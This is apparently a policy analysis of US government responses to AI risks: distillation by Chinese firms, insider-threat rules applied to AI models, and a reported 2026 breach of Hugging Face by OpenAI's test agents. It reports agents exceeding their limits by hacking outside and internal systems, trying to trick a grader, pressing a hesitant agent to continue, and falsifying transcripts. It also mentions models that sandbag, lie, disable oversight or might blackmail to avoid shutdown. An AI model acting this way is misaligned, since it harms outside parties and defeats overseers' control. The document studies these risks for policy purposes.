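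Secretly weakened answers could make control research harder. If an outside evaluator finds that a model performs worse than it should on some tasks, the model may be sabotaging its work by holding back on purpose, or the company may have mistaken the evaluator for a distiller and weakened the answers. The agencies recommend informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, which solves the problem for evaluators the company knows but not for a researcher who tests the model anonymously through an ordinary account.

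#### The Chinese response

None of the six companies had replied substantively when the first news reports appeared. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

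China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day, calling the charges groundless and threatening countermeasures if the US government used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said that American developers had also distilled Chinese models. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objected that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private interests.

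The ministry has its own interests to protect, but the last objection raises a fair question about where public help goes. When a competitor distils a model, the model's owner loses customers, so it already has a strong reason to pay for protection. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information about distillation by April. Much of the harm from distillation falls on the company, whereas the economic argument for state assistance is strongest where most of the harm falls on others.

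The agencies can reply that some of the harm falls on the public. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an American developer that the newest model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If distillation contributed to such a model, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company whose model was distilled, as it does when weights are stolen.

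Even so, the advisory supports the first part of the claim, that state assistance is directed at foreign adversaries. Three federal agencies named the culprits, described their methods and drew up countermeasures for a threat that the companies had already started organising against.

### Pressure from Congress and the White House

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had already sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The administration planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). Lawfare called the memo "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry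 Chinese developers.

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the theft of model weights, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna also warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known.

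A company could answer those questions fully without mentioning an attempt by its own model to copy itself, because the request concerns hostile actors trying to get in. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported that their agents had hacked outside systems. An additional question about unauthorised access to weights from any source would have covered both dangers.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, gave them briefings and documents. The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal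 systems.

The advice on sharing threat information and strengthening defences takes up about five of the 12 pages of recommendations, more than any other topic. In April, Congress's China committee had called for a centre where companies could, with the government's help, pool warnings about distillation, and a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga encouraged the same thing. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged CISA to set up the AI information-sharing centre that the administration's AI Action Plan had promised. Such a centre could also circulate reports about misaligned models at little extra cost if its rules allowed companies to submit them.

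The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen's recommendations include systematic testing of those models. A method that finds concealed behaviour in a Chinese model should often work on an American one too. If the agencies share their methods with American developers, this testing could therefore help much more against misaligned models than the advice on distillation would.

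Other proposals would give the NSA a larger role. PubKGroup's *House Bill Would Task NSA With Developing AI Security Playbook* describes one whose stated purpose is to counter China. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a more demanding bill, the American AI Security Act of November 2026, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. An executive order of 2 June provides only for voluntary access, for up to 30 days.

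Reviews under the bill would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These reviews test how a model could be misused, so a model can pass and still disobey its operator. Developers would have to disclose safety tests, which may include evidence of misalignment. But companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so a review tied to release would probably come too late to prevent a rogue internal deployment.

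### What the public can know about the spending

Nobody outside the government can say how much the NSA spends on helping AI companies. By law, the director of national intelligence publishes one total each year for the National Intelligence Program, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. The NSA's share is secret, and its AI centre has no public budget line. A budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 requested $10.8 billion for the agency, and the government has not published a comparable figure since.

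CISA publishes its budget, and MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators in November recommended giving the agency about $2.68 billion for fiscal year 2027. But that sum covers its work for water systems, hospitals, power grids and much else, so it does not show what the distillation advisory cost or how many people at CISA work on AI.

Some of the work is also secret. The House report has a classified annex, and the June executive order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, as a subcommittee chairman explained in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The lack of a public NSA programme on misaligned models is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The agency's protective mission would allow it to test whether models on classified networks obey their operators, and it could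 already be doing so without any effect on the published figures.

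## American insider-threat rules, written for people

Federal rules against insider threats cover anyone who uses a classified American network, including an AI company's employee on a government contract. The government adopted the rules in response to the WikiLeaks affair. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied classified files, which WikiLeaks published in 2010. Defences against hackers did not stop Manning, who had authorised access to the network.

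A committee that met after the leak proposed a new system of oversight, according to the White House, and President Obama adopted it in October 2011. *Executive Order 13587* (2011), in the Federal Register, requires every agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official responsible for protecting them, run an insider-threat programme and assess its own compliance. The order also created a task force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch.

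### How the programmes work

Obama issued the National Insider Threat Policy and the minimum standards in November 2012. Both appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Each agency's programme has to deter cleared employees from becoming threats, detect those who do, and limit the damage.

Deterrence relies mostly on fear of getting caught. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor what they do on its networks and use it against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. An on-screen banner repeats the warning. Agencies also train cleared employees within 30 days of arrival, and every year after that, on how foreign services recruit insiders and which signs to report in a colleague.

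To detect threats, agencies must be able to monitor users on every classified network. Analysts compare unusual activity with personnel records, including foreign travel, financial disclosures, polygraph results and disciplinary files. Continuous vetting adds automated record checks between an employee's scheduled background investigations.

Suppose monitoring software flags an analyst who has started printing files about a country she does not cover. The printing might be innocent, but her records show that she also took an undeclared trip abroad and suddenly paid off a large debt. The agency can now question her, suspend her access or refer the case to the FBI.

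### Who counts as an insider

Most of the official definitions refer to human beings:

- The national policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a government resource. An insider threat is the danger that this person will use "her/his authorized access" to harm national security.
- The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024) extends the term to former staff, as "any person who has, or once had, authorized access".
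- For companies with classified contracts, an insider means "cleared contractor personnel with authorized access", according to *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.
- CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also uses "his or her authorized access".

Few readers would take "personnel" to include an AI agent, but other parts of the rules could cover one. The Pentagon defines authorised access as holding an active card, pass or credential that opens a building or a network, and an agent can have a credential. The 2011 order covers "all users of classified computer networks", so the monitoring software probably records what an agent's account does, whether or not anyone considers the agent an insider.

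The rules can also cover an agent's actions through its user. An insider threat can be unwitting, so an employee whose agent leaks documents may count as one even if the agent does not. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes an incident that would fit, in which a contractor reportedly gave an agent login details for a Pentagon network. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says the allegations have no merit. If an agent works through an employee's login, however, the records may not show whether the employee or the agent took a given action.

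The directive that governs monitoring on national security systems is for official use only, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal*, so outsiders cannot determine how far the monitoring extends. The directive may already count software agents as users.

### The case for treating models as insiders

In their June 2026 memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and two colleagues want the government to treat the models it uses as possible insider threats. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They reduce the official definitions to two conditions: an insider has authorised access, and takes actions that can damage national security, deliberately or not. They argue that models now meet both.

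There is little doubt that AI models have access to sensitive government systems. The Pentagon has put models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its designations for systems that hold classified data. GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, and in a June memo the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*.

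Most of the evidence about harmful actions by models comes from tests. Pistillo and colleagues match what models did in those tests to the categories that federal guidance uses for people. A model that secretly reports its users to outsiders would be leaking if the information were classified. One that tampers with a system would be committing sabotage, a little like Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco control over parts of its own network. A model that copies out its own weights might be guilty of theft.

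In tests, models have also lied about what they did and tried to disable the systems that oversee them. Pistillo and colleagues compare this to human insiders who hid their actions for decades. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to Moscow, is the best-known example.

A model that misbehaves in a controlled, adversarial test will not necessarily do so once an agency deploys it. Testers deliberately create situations in which misconduct is possible and often tempting, so the rate of sabotage in a test is a poor estimate of the rate on a Pentagon network, which might be far lower.

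The caveat weakens the memorandum less than it may seem to. Insider-threat programmes cover every cleared employee, though nearly all are loyal, because a few disloyal ones can do enormous damage. By the same reasoning, an agency should monitor a model that has sensitive access and is capable of misusing it, even if misuse is unlikely.

Pistillo and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that models may now pose a higher risk than employees because insider-threat programmes cover only employees. Their conclusion would follow if a model were about as likely as a cleared employee to misuse its access, but nobody knows whether it is.

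They make three recommendations:

1. Agencies should test models adversarially, in conditions that resemble the intended use, to learn whether a model can misuse its access and whether it tends to.
2. They should monitor models continuously after deployment, so that they can report and block misaligned actions promptly.
3. They should adopt control measures, and keep improving them, to prevent harm from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring.

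The memorandum also calls for rules on which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and for a formal review when a model behaves that way. An agency would then have to keep confirming that a model was reliable instead of deciding once, at purchase. This goes further than Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), which focused on testing before and during early deployment. Apollo could gain work if agencies followed the advice on testing, but anyone can check the gap in the definitions by reading them.

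### How far a model resembles a human insider

Pistillo and colleagues describe the risk from models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. This is about right for the harm itself, since a classified cable on a public website does the same damage whether an analyst or an AI agent posted it.

In July 2025, Redwood Research concluded in *What's worse, spies or schemers?* that defences against spies will not be enough against scheming models (misaligned models that hide their aims), although many of the measures can be extended to them. It put the odds of having a problem with spies at roughly 80%, and with scheming models at roughly 25%.

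At those odds, scheming models are the greater danger overall only if they would do more than 3.2 times (80 divided by 25) as much harm as spies. Redwood finds scheming models more worrying than spies if each problem arises, but does not say by how much. The odds are also guesses, which Redwood wrote with question marks.

**Copies of one model may share the same aims.** Redwood Research points out that it is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's employees are spies. But a model that schemes in one place may well be scheming everywhere the organisation uses it.

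Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal. The expected number of disloyal employees is one. The chance of at least one is about 63%, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million.

The agency also runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned copies is again one. But if all the copies share the same aims, there is a 99.9% chance that none is misaligned and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are. An insider-threat programme that works well against an occasional bad employee has not been tested against 1,000 misaligned copies at once. Training people to report suspicious colleagues, for example, works only because most colleagues are loyal.

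Real copies may differ more than this, because agencies give them different instructions and sometimes further training. The true risk probably lies between the two extremes.

**Prosecution cannot deter a model.** A model has no career, savings or liberty to lose, so the signed agreements and warning banners have no obvious effect on it. A developer could threaten to retrain the model or shut it down, but the threat may not deter it the way prosecution deters an employee. The threat might even backfire, since Apollo Research has warned that a scheming model could blackmail its government users to avoid being shut down.

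Vetting does not work on a model either, so investigators lack much of the personal evidence that might help them interpret suspicious network activity.

**An agency can test a model far more freely than an employee.** Testers can put a model through thousands of invented situations without it retaining any memory of them. Employees remember tests and can tell each other about them, and the national policy requires agencies to respect their right to privacy. An agency can also control most of a model's input, whereas employees spend most of their lives out of the agency's sight.

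An agency that catches a model in serious misconduct also has evidence about every copy of it and can experiment on the model to find out more, whereas unmasking a spy may teach the agency nothing about other spies. However, a model may have abilities that its testers have not discovered, while the range of human ability is well known.

With models, an agency loses deterrence and most of vetting, but far better opportunities for testing partly offset the loss. The memorandum's recommendations reflect these differences better than the phrase "functionally indistinguishable" does, since no agency would subject its staff to the adversarial testing that Pistillo and colleagues propose for models.

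Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that it was treating each AI agent "just like a human operator", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The agents start with few permissions, people check their work, and the command plans to loosen the restrictions gradually. Eubank said that none had strayed yet.

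This is a sensible way to start, but a good record means less for a model than for a soldier, because developers replace their models every few months and an old model's record is only weak evidence about its successor.

### What an amendment could fix

The gap in wording would be fairly easy to close. Under the 2011 order, the task force can change the minimum standards if it has the funds. Otherwise, it can recommend changes to the White House budget office or to the office that oversees classified information. The Pentagon can revise its own instruction. The definition for contractors is in a federal regulation, which would take longer to change. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a 2016 statute that refers to "a person", and only Congress can amend it.

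Agencies have revised some of these documents without extending them to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite the Pentagon's 2014 instruction, which the department had already replaced in December 2024. The new version still refers to a person. This omission is understandable, since few AI agents had access to sensitive networks at the time.

The omission of AI systems as a source of insider risk is harder to excuse in CISA's voluntary guide to insider threats, which the agency revised in September 2026 for the first time in six years. The new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not cover insider risk from AI systems themselves.

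David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity firm Trellix, wants the government to amend its existing rules to explain what they mean for agents. He described its efforts so far as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

The drafters would need to do more than add "or AI system" after "person". For example, the 2011 order bars insider-threat programmes from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but it mentions only disclosures by government employees and contractors. If a model reported an official's wrongdoing to an inspector general, the agency would have to decide whether the report was a protected disclosure or a leak.

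Even with better-worded rules, an agency would not know which models to trust. A security officer deciding whether to give an employee access to secrets can apply common guidelines and draw on a long history of earlier cases. For a model, the officer would have test results that might have missed the problem. Apollo Research acknowledged in 2025 that a failure to find scheming does not prove that a model is not scheming. Agencies would need research to determine which signs should disqualify a model and how reliably a test or a monitor can find them.

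Some of the shortfall is due to neither cause. A Pentagon bulletin found that 44% of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents did, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. Organisations already know how to log what software does, so many could improve a good deal without waiting for new research or regulation.

Agencies are also restricting AI agents under ordinary cybersecurity policy. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said he would not give an agent his own privileges. But he doubted that his department had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step, while an official from Customs and Border Protection insisted that a person must always be involved. The NSA and its foreign partners have also recommended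 rigorous monitoring of agents, but only as guidance.

Agents on government networks are therefore still under some restraint, despite the gap in the insider-threat rules. The main problem is probably that no one has a clear duty to find out whether a model is misusing its legitimate access. An amendment that created this duty could also help fund the missing research, because agencies would need methods that do not yet exist.

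Even so, an amendment would do little for an AI company outside its government work. According to the eCFR, contractors with classified work must run insider-threat programmes under a named senior official, but the rules cover harm to a contractor's own information only where it affects the duty to protect classified information. An unreleased model on an unclassified research cluster would usually fall outside the rules, so the company would not break them by failing to monitor it, even if the model copied out its weights or ran without supervision.

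Companies could still use any methods the government developed for its own networks. Chris Harris of DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, told IT Brew that the government cannot help the private sector at the necessary scale because it concentrates on its more protected networks. He said it can, however, share what it learns about good practice.

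## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own research machines broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until nine days after the attack began.

### What the agents did

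OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

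METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with help from a Redwood Research employee. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

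The agents reached the internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents had deep access but did little damage. According to an account quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. The agents also gained nothing, because most already had the string they needed and OpenAI's grader did not make the further check they were trying to defeat.

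Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned.

Part of the episode also resembled a rogue internal deployment. Between 13 and 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster.

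### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents' messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

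OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant the messages were. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The breach gives some support to the third step of the claim, that nobody but the state will pay enough, because OpenAI had not used known and affordable measures. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this test.

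OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, since it could not measure a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. But a monitor that only raises an alarm when agents leave the test environment would not spoil the measurement.

The economic argument about costs that fall on outsiders helps explain the gap. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, so much of the immediate cost fell on Hugging Face, which had to contain the attack, replace stolen credentials and hire investigators.

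After the breach, OpenAI stopped all work on the model that had led the attack, delayed its most advanced training runs and assigned much more computing power to monitoring its models' reasoning, though no law required it to. The third step is therefore too strong for failures that become public and embarrass the company. It is more plausible for the period before such a failure, when warnings are easy to dismiss.

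OpenAI also restricted internet access and tightened control over its model weights, so in this case measures against misaligned models also provided some protection against espionage.

### Other incidents, and what caused them

On 9 September the Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI's agents had also used more than 10 other, previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned messages earlier in the year. The journalists judged that this fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

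By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. According to Mother Jones, these included two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and agents had also interacted with Census Bureau data. OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach.

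Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and so did the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | What the agents did | Main explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Misaligned behaviour |
| Anthropic | Entered the production systems of three organisations | Misconfigured tests |
| Google | Entered systems belonging to three companies | Misconfigured test |
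| Meta | Broke into an outside company and changed its internal systems | Misconfigured test |
| AISI | Took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs | Internet access deliberately allowed, some safeguards switched off |

Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's incidents all happened in tests involving the security firm Irregular. Separately, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testers had reported incidents with its models. It attributed them to the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

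A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach a real company's systems, but not always why it attacked them. In one of Anthropic's cases, the misconfiguration almost fully explains the attack, because the test gave the model a fictional target whose name matched a real company's web address. The model was attacking roughly what it had been told to attack. But at least some of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was not their target.

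The British incident falls somewhere in between. An agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer maintainer of free software to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agent did not escape. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*.

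Mondaq's article warns that treating these incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. A company can fix a misconfigured test by checking its network settings. If its models look for ways around those settings, the company also needs monitoring and other control measures.

Companies have some reason to attribute such incidents to a faulty test set-up, especially a contractor's, because that reflects less badly on the model they sell. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

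### Who told the government, and how it reacted

Hugging Face went to the authorities before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it.

- **16 July.** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach and said that the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face, which by then had reported it to the FBI, according to Fortune (2026).
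- **21 July.** OpenAI told the public. It had already briefed the Trump administration, a person familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- **23 July.** A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).
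- **24 July.** The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, published a notice on the opportunities and risks of such agents.
- **31 July.** House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that it had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time.
- **4 August.** State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. The inquiry involved 15 Republican attorneys general, according to Whitford (2026), in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*.

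The White House also summoned representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the failures, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Agents Attack*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington anyway in the last week of July to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs. Casar (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released them. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. He also complained that the agents' activity was more extensive than OpenAI had first disclosed (Blumenthal 2026).

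### Whether any agency had authority

The FBI can investigate a computer break-in no matter who is behind it, so the attack on Hugging Face fell within its mission. It is less clear whether OpenAI committed a crime. Schneier asks why the government has not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

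A court convicted the student, Robert Morris, under the same law. But Morris had released the program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. *AI Gone Rogue*, by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, treats it as an open question whether the law could apply to a company whose agent acted on its own (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

No federal agency had a clear duty to find out what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. As of 9 September, Congress had passed no law on how companies should report such incidents or who should investigate them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA expected to finish a reporting rule in the autumn, but the rule covers operators of critical infrastructure, not AI developers, as Goryachev notes in a blog post. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber threats, might have taken the case, but the administration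 had cut it in January 2025.

State laws probably did not fill the gap. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same four ways. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions, all of which must hold:

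1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This strengthens the case that the first condition holds. The third condition is still doubtful, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

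The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. According to the OECD's machine-written summary *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI over the agents' activity.

The evidence supports a weak version of the claim's second step, that restraining a company's own model lies outside the agencies' missions. No charter is known to have stopped an American agency from helping OpenAI or to have required one to examine the company's failure. OpenAI has not said that it asked for such help, so the case cannot show whether an agency would have refused. One incident also cannot show how agencies divide their budgets.

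### Who investigated and who helped

Most of the help that OpenAI and Hugging Face have described came from private organisations. OpenAI's account of its response mentions its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the companies affected, but no government body. The FBI may be investigating without saying so.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

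The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat or the later attack on its internal network. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its findings. A government investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation and could choose what to examine.

Hugging Face stopped the attack with its own staff and AI agents, and hired outside forensic specialists. Its engineers had to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's logs. The leading American model they tried first refused to help because its safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker, so they used open models instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security teams.

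A government could have helped with this problem at little cost. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, proposes a federal strategy to give agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the most capable models for defence. A company like Hugging Face would benefit only if the strategy also covered AI platforms. Such access would help against either a foreign intelligence service or a misaligned model.

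### If a foreign service had done it

Schneier writes that if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model, the breach would have caused "an international crisis". This is a guess, but a reasonable one given the government's other actions in 2026.

In September, three agencies publicly named six Chinese companies over distillation, which involves no break-in. If the attacker had been foreign, the NSA could also have searched foreign communications for the people responsible and their next targets, but its intelligence mission gave it no such role in the Hugging Face breach.

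The government had also shown it would give orders to an AI company over a foreign threat. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models worldwide because of concerns about users' nationality, and lifted the order 18 days later. In August, AI Central called this the government's only tested intervention. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when to shut down the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face.

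The government had some good reasons to treat this breach differently from foreign espionage. A foreign intelligence service would keep what it had stolen, deny responsibility and perhaps break in again. OpenAI admitted what had happened, turned off the agents and worked with the victim, so the government had no culprit to find and little reason to threaten retaliation. But OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence about its own mistakes, and its cooperation was a poor substitute for the power to demand that evidence.

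### The proposals that followed

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed two bills, one of them with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Their joint bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was proposed in July and would require leading developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to Lieu's office. It would not have solved the main problem at OpenAI, because the company could already stop its agents. OpenAI began to do so soon after the alert on 19 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

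Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this problem more directly. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones.

If the law had applied to the problem OpenAI found on 5 July, a report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. If it had applied to the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack began. The law's value would therefore depend on whether it covered early, ambiguous signs and whether the department had staff who could recognise their importance.

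Policy researchers have mostly asked for compulsory reporting and outside scrutiny:

- **Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).** Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, argues that the breach exposed deep flaws in both companies' security and the regulation of AI. The paper calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of testing breaches and federal oversight, according to a summary from a Mexican university, UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*.
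- **Brennan Center.** Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures as a first step towards meaningful regulation.
- **Institute for Law & AI.** Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers and to see how companies use unreleased models. To keep costs down, they would allow slower reporting for most incidents and let companies combine and anonymise some reports.
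- **Covino and colleagues** want standard rules on what companies must report and to whom. They would also require companies to reserve a minimum amount of computing power for defensive research if other incentives proved insufficient.

Of the proposals, the minimum for computing power addresses the third step of the claim most directly, because it would make companies pay for defences in advance. The reporting proposals might address it indirectly, since a company that has to disclose its near misses has more reason to prevent them.

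So far, the federal response has been voluntary. On 9 September Axios reported that the White House's framework for testing models before release had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, and an official said work with industry to implement it was continuing. A framework tied to release would also not have covered the model that led the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. Covino and colleagues therefore want the framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

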